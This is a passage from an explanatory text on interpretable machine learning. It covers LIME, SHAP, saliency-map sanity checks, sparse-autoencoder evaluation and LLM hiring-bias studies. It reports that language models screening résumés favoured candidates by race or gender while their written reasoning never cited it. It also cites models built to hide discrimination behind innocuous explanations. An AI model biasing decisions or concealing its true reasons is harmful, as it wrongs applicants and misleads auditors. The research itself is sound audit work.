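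A large Rashomon set can contain equally accurate models that disagree about the same person, in which case the decision depends on which model the developers chose. Rudin sees this as an opportunity, since experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them or add a requirement such as fairness without losing accuracy. But a feature that matters in one good model may be irrelevant in another, so seeing exactly how a readable model reached a prediction does not necessarily explain why people reoffend or fall ill.

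### Images, text and language models

Rudin's claim about simple models applies to data in tables. In images, sound and text, a single pixel or letter means little by itself, and neural networks are far more accurate than models a person could follow from beginning to end.

For images, Rudin and collaborators propose networks that are partly interpretable. Their bird classifier learns typical parts from its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares patches of a new photograph with these parts and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The similarities are part of the calculation, so they can't misrepresent it in the way a post hoc explanation can. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But ordinary neural layers still calculate the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that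 the network matched two heads but not whether it compared their colour, outline or background.

No model that a person could fully follow can write and answer questions the way a large language model does. Developers therefore need to judge whether a particular decision requires a language model. A lender might use one to draft letters to applicants but still decide their applications with a score based on three features.

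### Models that are simple only in form

Some models belong to an interpretable family but are too large for anyone to follow. For example, people can easily read a decision tree with five questions but can't follow one with thousands. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have had hundreds or thousands of branching points. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, people can read the pneumonia model's 46 curves one at a time but can't understand the model as a whole.

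Rudin points out that each person may need to see only a small part of a large model. A lender could have hundreds of rules for refusing loans and still give each refused applicant one complete and truthful reason, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. But an applicant who fixed that problem might then fail under another rule, and an auditor would still have to read every rule.

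A short model can still depend on opaque features. "Refuse anyone with a credit score below 600" is a one-line rule, but an applicant who doesn't know how the credit score works learns very little from it. The same would be true of a points system that used a neural network's rating of an X-ray, or a language model's judgement of whether a patient's notes sounded worrying. Rudin's claim applies only to features that are meaningful in themselves, and developers who start from free text or images have to create such features first.

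### An experiment in which a clear model did not help

Even a model that is short, clear and based on familiar features may not help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw a version with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights and half saw only the model's output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

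In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although most would have done better by accepting them.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the weights showed its cause. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

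Two further experiments suggested that the numbers had distracted people. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the clear model corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the clear model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

The participants were lay people who received a flat fee, so a professional valuer might have noticed more, and the evidence about errors comes from two unusual apartments. The experiment does not test Rudin's claim that interpretable models help developers find faults. The pneumonia researchers had medical knowledge and plenty of time to study their rules, while these participants saw one apartment after another. The experiment does refute the assumption that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it makes a mistake. A team that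 chooses an interpretable model still has to test it with its users, and a warning about unusual cases may help those users more than a list of weights.

### When each choice makes sense

An interpretable model is the better starting point when the data are tabular, the features are meaningful, the outcome is hard to predict and a mistake could seriously harm someone. It is also useful when the person deciding has information the model lacks, as a judge does. A model with few inputs also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If each answer on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

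A black box makes more sense when the data are images, sound or free text, or when it is much more accurate than an interpretable model and people can check its results. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and for tasks such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a doctor can see and correct a mistake.

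For the cases in between, a team can train a strong black box and several interpretable models and test them all on the same data. Rudin approves of using black boxes this way, to find out what accuracy is possible. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, although EBMs had a slight lead, so it is worth trying several. They also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

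If the accuracy gap between the black box and the interpretable model is within the margin of error, the black box has no demonstrated advantage. If the gap is larger, the team can look for a missing feature or combination of features that would close it. If a gap remains, the team can calculate how many more errors the interpretable model would make. For a lender, a gap of half a percentage point means 50 more wrong decisions among 10,000 loan applicants, which it has to weigh against the errors that reading the model might reveal.

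Companies have little reason to make this comparison, because it is hard to charge for a formula short enough to fit on an index card. Rudin therefore suggested forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would be useful whichever side is right about accuracy, because a hospital or court could see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain from the black box before giving up a model it can read.

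## Checking that an explanation describes the model

A team that chooses a black box and plans to explain its outputs afterwards has to check that the explanations are faithful to the model. An absurd explanation may accurately describe an absurd model, so the team can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation sounds sensible. The right check depends on what the explanation method calculates.

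### How LIME explains one output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the assumption that even a complicated model often behaves simply near any one input. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered copies of that input. If a classifier has sorted a message into some category, LIME makes the copies by deleting random words. It then looks for the weighted sum that makes this total as small as possible:

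total over all copies of: closeness to the original × (classifier's output − weighted sum's output)²

The weighted sum may use only a few words, perhaps ten, so that a person can read it. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier labelled 94% of the test messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one message gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. A reader of the explanation could tell that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

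LIME is meant to match the model only near the input it explains. If the model behaves in a complicated way even there, no short weighted sum will fit, but users can detect this by checking how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs for the altered copies of the input. Some failures come from the choice of features. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important image patches cannot explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. LIME also alters the copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the resulting uncertainty is too important to overlook.

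### How SHAP shares out an output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to calculate each player's fair share of a team's winnings, called a Shapley value. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 60, and that the lender can also find out what the model would score with some of the information missing:

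| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Income only | 30 |
| Debt only | 20 |
| Income and debt | 60 |

If income is added first, it raises the score by 20, from 10 to 30. If it is added after debt, it raises the score by 40, from 20 to 60. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 30. Debt raises the score by 10 if it is added first and by 30 if it is added second, so its value is 20. The starting score and the two values add up to the output, since 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. Together the features raise the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits these extra points equally between them.

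With more features, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

value of a feature = average over all orders of (score once the feature is added − score just before)

Twenty features can be present or missing in more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. The values must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes in a way that makes the feature matter at least as much as before. The theorem makes SHAP look more objective than it is, because it takes as given the model's score for each combination of features. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results, as though the features were unrelated.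 If people with small incomes rarely have large mortgages, SHAP will still run the model on made-up cases that have both. The training data may include nobody like that, but the model's scores for these cases still affect the explanation.

### Why methods disagree about the same output

LIME can give different numbers for the same applicant, depending on how it weights the copies of the application. Suppose it gives the complete application full weight, an application with one feature missing half weight, and an empty one a quarter. The best-fitting weighted sum gives income about 33 and debt about 23. As LIME puts more of the weight on the copies nearest to the original, the numbers approach 40 and 30, which is how far the score drops when only income or only debt is missing. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes LIME's procedure produce the Shapley values, which are 30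 and 20 in this example.

All of these pairs describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions. An applicant who wants to know how much would be lost without the income figure should be told 40, not 30. The methods agree here that income matters more, but with many features they often disagree on the order of importance.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. They were concerned when methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, but they did not expect the numbers to match. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy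 count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues defined several measures of how closely two explanations agree. The simplest is the share of top features that the explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. They tested six explanation methods on four datasets and found that disagreement was common. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

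This study is several years old, but Moshkovitz and colleagues' 2026 survey suggests that the problem persists, since many respondents still did not know how to check an explanation. Choosing the answer most methods agree on does not solve the problem, because similar methods can make the same mistake.

### Null tests

A null test changes or randomises something that an explanation should depend on and checks whether the explanation changes too. If the explanation stays the same, it does not describe that thing. Anthropic used the same logic in its steering experiment, which compared meaningful directions with random ones.

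In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied two null tests to explanations of image classifiers. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. They compare the second test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that looked the same afterwards would not show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

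The simplest saliency map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses activations from a late layer. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

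Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's value by a measure of its influence, so the original picture remains visible in the resulting map. After the researchers had randomised much of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, although the pixels that counted for and against the answer had changed completely. Someone judging by eye could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

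Later work made it less certain which methods pass the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. In its tests, Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published list of good and bad methods and should run the test on its own model and scans. The test has become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new method for explaining image classifiers.

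An explanation can pass a null test and still be useless. For example, a map that changed at random whenever the weights changed would pass. To test a specific claim, researchers have to change the feature it describes and see how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters between two X-rays.

People can also deliberately design models to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided only by race or gender but whose explanations looked innocuous. They found that LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP. Later researchers have tried to make the methods harder to fool, as in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator still shouldn't accept a lender's attributions as proof that the lender doesn't discriminate.

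### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Researchers also need to know whether a network uses the concepts in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns from the network's activations, or whether those concepts are artifacts of the autoencoder.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, represents each fragment of text at its twelfth layer as a list of 2,304 numbers. A typical SAE for this layer has a dictionary of 73,728 directions, 32 times as many. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a strength for each direction, almost all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss:

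loss = average of (squared distance between the activations and the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

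Suppose the activations are two numbers, 6 and 8, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly by using the first two directions with strengths 6 and 8, which gives a penalty of 14λ. It can also use the third direction alone with strength 10, which gives a penalty of 10λ, so training favours using the third direction alone.

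That is the right answer if (0.6, 0.8) stands for one concept. But the network may have added together two separate concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that always appear together in these proportions. The SAE would then merge them, and the loss would not reveal the mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that accurate reconstruction from a few directions will lead the SAE to the real concepts.

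### Whether SAEs find features that are known to be there

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (first published in February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this hope on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each set of activations by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, setting each to the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

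The designs differ in how they keep most strengths at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more directions than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction. Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries of several sizes.

To measure success, the researchers compared each true feature with the closest learned direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this both with equally common features and with features whose frequency varied widely, as it does in real models:

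| Design | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance is 0% if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 100% if it is perfect. Someone who looked only at this figure would have thought the designs equally good.

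The 7–9% of features that the SAEs found were mostly the most common ones, which makes the result less damning. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE that finds only those still describes much of what happens. But it would be a poor tool for an auditor, because dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare. This defence does not apply to the test with equally common features, where three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of them.

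TopK's success shows that failure is not inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions that reconstruct the activations well. TopK also came closest to the true features on a more realistic artificial benchmark with correlated features.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a similar failure in a different artificial setting, where some features appeared only together with others. None of 200 trained SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest match. The SAEs spread each input over about ten times too many directions, rather than merging features as theory had suggested they might. The experiment covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of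 settings.

### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by indirect scores. To test interpretability, one language model describes a direction based on the passages that activate that direction most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 further passages will activate it. To test probing, researchers pick the single direction that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and measure how accurately it classifies new ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on either test. To test editing, they try to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

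Korznikov and colleagues ran a null test on these scores. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in the normal way and then trained others in which some part had to stay random. If the scores measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, they should fall sharply when it can't learn them. These are the results for the BatchTopK design:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
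| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The partly random SAEs scored up to 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In the probing test, the SAE with fixed random directions kept about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. One likely reason is that the dictionary has 73,728 directions, so some will match almost any property by chance, and the probing test picks the best.

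The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and several layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. At a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 on probing, while versions with random parts scored at most 0.74.

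The directions in the most successful baseline were also only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction confined in this way has practically no chance of lining up with a given true feature. However, a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until their similarity is 0.6, which might be enough to do well on these tests. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, so the freedom to turn explains some of the result but not most of it.

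### What the random baselines show

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on these scores. An SAE whose directions are largely random can score highly on interpretability or probing, so a high score does not show that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. Trained SAEs may still have found those concepts, even if they score about the same as the largely random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

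This also affects the researchers' conclusion about TopK. On real activations, TopK SAEs with random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones, so the researchers attributed TopK's success on artificial data to the simplified setting. But they based this on the same scores they had just discredited. TopK might be recovering many real features in Gemma, and these tests could not show it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) ran the null test by randomizing the language model instead of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives.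 A direction that responds to the word "Paris" is easy to describe, but it may reflect the text and not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but insufficient without random baselines.

### Better tests, and what they have found so far

One proposed check is to retrain an SAE from a different random start and see whether it finds the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison between trained and random networks using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Features reappeared across SAE training runs only when the network itself had been trained, so reproducibility distinguished trained from random networks better than interpretability scores, which were high for both.

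SAEs don't do especially well on this measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear in a second run. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of stable features kept growing as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion fragments of text, but some instability remained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE trained on 5 million fragments recovered much of the performance of one trained on 500 million, but warns that its features may not be reproducible. Other researchers are redesigning SAEs so that separate runs agree, as in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Even if runs agree, the features may not be real, because every run could merge the same two concepts.

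Chanin examined the scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and concluded that two of the tests should be dropped. Both remove directions from an SAE and check whether this affects only the intended concept, but their scores could fall as an SAE received more training. On artificial data, one of them ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 ordinary ones.

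The other tests are noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin ran the standard probing test repeatedly on one SAE, the results varied so much that a difference between two single runs would have to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable. The gap in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, between 0.72 and 0.69, is smaller than that. They averaged three runs, but the test may still have been too imprecise to detect a real advantage. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of about 0.004, so repeating the random baselines with it would be more informative. However, even this version did poorly at distinguishing SAEs of similar design.

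Some researchers have begun to report random baselines alongside their results. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to numerical summaries of places on the Earth's surface. On one dataset, with 16 active directions, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for an SAE with fixed random directions. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model that predicts the course of patients' diseases. Its trained SAE left only 0.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for random directions, but the random directions did better on some measures of how closely a feature is tied to particular medical contexts. As expected, training greatly improved reconstruction in both studies. The second study's results again suggest that a feature can look meaningful without having been learned.

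A real feature should also stay active when a writer rewords the same idea. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Common features nearly always stayed active after a paraphrase. Rare ones did so about 65% of the time when the SAE could use 32 directions at once, but only 50% when it could use 128, even though the larger limit improved reconstruction. Many rare features are only just strong enough for the SAE to select them, so a small change of wording can make them inactive. A change to the training procedure raised the rate at which rare features stayed active by nearly nine percentage points.

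Even a well-labelled feature may not have a predictable effect on the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the output changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more consistent than features involved in operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effect of a copying feature depends on the word being copied.

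An auditor who finds a direction labelled "deception" should treat the label as a hypothesis and test it by changing that direction in the situations that matter. Finding no such direction is even weaker evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives several possible explanations for a failed search, including the training data and the limits built into the dictionary, so the model may well have the concept even if the SAE does not represent it.

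## Testing on real data and under realistic conditions

An explanation can be faithful to a model on the inputs researchers tested and still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. Real data does not guarantee a realistic test. The first neural networks for detecting COVID-19 learned from real X-rays, but the positive and negative images came from different sources, which would not happen in a hospital.

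### Five meanings of "real-world"

Researchers use "real-world" for at least five conditions, and a study can meet one of them without meeting the others.

| Condition | In a study of hiring | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | Résumés that people wrote to get jobs | A method copes with messy inputs; a pattern exists outside the laboratory |
| A model of the kind in use | The model that employers' software runs on | A current product has a fault, or a remedy would fix it |
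| Realistic instructions | A prompt like the ones employers write | A safeguard will hold in use |
| True frequency of cases | The usual mix of strong and weak applicants | How many alarms are false; how many people a fault affects |
| Live operation | Recruiters using the tool on incoming applications | People make better decisions |

A study needs realistic conditions only if its claim depends on them, so a study of how a small network does arithmetic can do without them. Orgad and colleagues accept simplified settings as controlled tests but warn that the results may not carry over to realistic ones. For example, many mechanistic studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single fragment of text, while ordinary users ask for long answers.

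Testers can easily overlook how often the cases they want to detect occur in real use. Suppose a probe catches 90% of scans that show a tumour and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the test scans show a tumour, about 95% of the probe's alarms are correct. If only one scan in 100 does, about 15% are correct, because healthy scans are so much more common. The same issue arises in a fraud-detection study described in the section on testing with users. In live operation, users also react to the system, and incoming data gradually drifts away from the training data, which affects the running costs discussed in the next section.

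### How realistic prompts brought bias back

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applicants. Two studies from 2023 found that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove most of its bias by race and gender. Tamkin and colleagues tested this with short scenarios written by a language model, and Veldanda and colleagues used real résumés with the names changed.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether telling models not to discriminate still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer would write. They used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. Each model was given the same résumé under names and pronouns that suggested a black or white, male or female candidate, and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers measured bias as the percentage-point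 difference in interview rates between groups. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness, and the main results are averages over the four.

With simple prompts, the gaps were about two points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose to 11 points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of six to nine points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking these commercial models to write brief reasoning before answering removed the gap. Gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to select only candidates in roughly the top 10%. For this test they used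 the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Across all these conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Meta's careers page praises diversity, which may have caused the gaps, but the researchers found gaps of similar size after deleting every such passage. They also found the same pattern with details from General Motors and Palantir, so the cause remains unclear.

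Stricter selection may be part of the explanation. With simple prompts, the four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. At 95%, the acceptance rates of two equally large groups can differ by at most ten points. With the realistic prompt, Mistral accepted only 40%. The simple tests would still be inadequate, because an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots has to reject nearly everyone.

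The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's identity changed. On one résumé, the model described a career in government and the military as transferable experience and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but counted the same career against the candidate and recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker. A single reversal proves little, since any small edit can change the decision in a borderline case, so the evidence of bias is the average gap.

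The size of that gap is less certain than the published error bars suggest. They were calculated as if the four anti-discrimination instructions were independent experiments, but all four used the same résumés. For a new set of résumés, the uncertainty could be up to twice as large.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. They used a technique called affine concept editing, which has four steps:

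1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as black and white candidates, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual variation, so that a few highly variable numbers do not dominate, and scale the whole to length one. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint of the two positions.
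4. When the model reads a résumé, move each activation along u until it reaches the midpoint.

In symbols, the last step is:

new activation = old activation − (position along u − midpoint) × u

Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and −1 along u, so the midpoint is 0.5. An activation at 1.8 moves down by 1.3 to the midpoint, and one at −0.7 moves up by 1.2. If activations had only two numbers and u were (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 0) would have the position 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8. Subtracting 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.22, −1.04), whose position is 0.5. The activation changes only along u, so most of the information about the candidate survives.

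A steering vector of the kind Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would move both activations by the same amount, leaving them 2.5 apart. After the midpoint edit, the model can no longer distinguish the two candidates by their position along u, although it might still do so in other ways. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, in every layer and at every fragment of text.

They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero, a simpler edit, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. If both groups lie far from zero, say at 42 and 39, moving everything to zero produces activations unlike any the model normally has. Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large, which may be why these models were so sensitive to the edit.

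### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every condition tested, and usually below one. The researchers had calculated the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' artificial scenarios, so the edit worked on real résumés that they had not used to design it.

The edit also helped when the résumé did not state the candidate's race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. With Meta's details in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap. The colleges differ in more than race, but the edit used a direction calculated from explicit racial signals, so it probably would not have removed a preference unrelated to race.

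The costs varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
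| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Raising white candidates' interview rate to match black candidates' would close a 12-point gap and lift the average by six points. Even if the gender gap were equally large, closing it in the same way would add at most another six. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

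The study had no measure of who was qualified, so an employer couldn't tell from it whether the additional interviews went to good candidates. A model that chose at random would also show no racial gap. The MMLU scores suggest that the edited models kept most of their general ability, but MMLU doesn't test how well a model judges job applicants.

The study meets some of the five conditions. The résumés were real, and employers could have been using the commercial models in 2025. But the edit requires access to activations, so the researchers could try it only on the four open-weight models. The prompts were more realistic than earlier ones but usually lacked a detailed job description, and all the résumés came from one field. No recruiter took part, and no company used the edited models to hire anyone. The results are good evidence that an anti-discrimination prompt can fail when the context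 changes and that an internal edit can still work, but they do not show that the edit would make actual hiring fairer.

The researchers also tried to use sparse autoencoders to predict which models would become biased. Models with more features related to race and gender seemed to develop larger gaps. But the researchers had few models and many ways to analyse them, and the method gave inconsistent results when used to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail.

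### Tests on other and newer models

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same résumé collection to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A language model suggested characteristics that might influence a decision. An automated procedure then added or removed each one and recorded whether the decision changed. They counted a bias as hidden if the written reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the reversed decisions.

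The procedure found hidden biases favouring women in five models and candidates with black-sounding names in five. The effects were three to five points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had reported. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is because their models wrote out reasoning first. They also call their figures lower bounds, since their strict statistical tests discard weak effects. But discarding weak effects tends to raise the average of those that remain, so the figures may be overestimates.

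Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned race much more often than the other models' did. One race-related characteristic came up in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. So the finding that written reasoning never mentions race does not hold for every model. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job description, for a software engineer, and did not test any internal remedy.

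The largest audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It matched invented candidates with 6,007 real job postings and tested each model on about 24,000 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured black candidates, by at most 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

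This is encouraging, but it does not show that newer models have overcome the problem Karvonen and Marks found. The prompts in this audit gave only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, with no company culture text or demand for strict selection. Models that looked fair under similarly simple prompts in 2025 became biased when given more context. Gao and colleagues also included no instruction against discrimination, so their audit cannot show whether such instructions have become more reliable.

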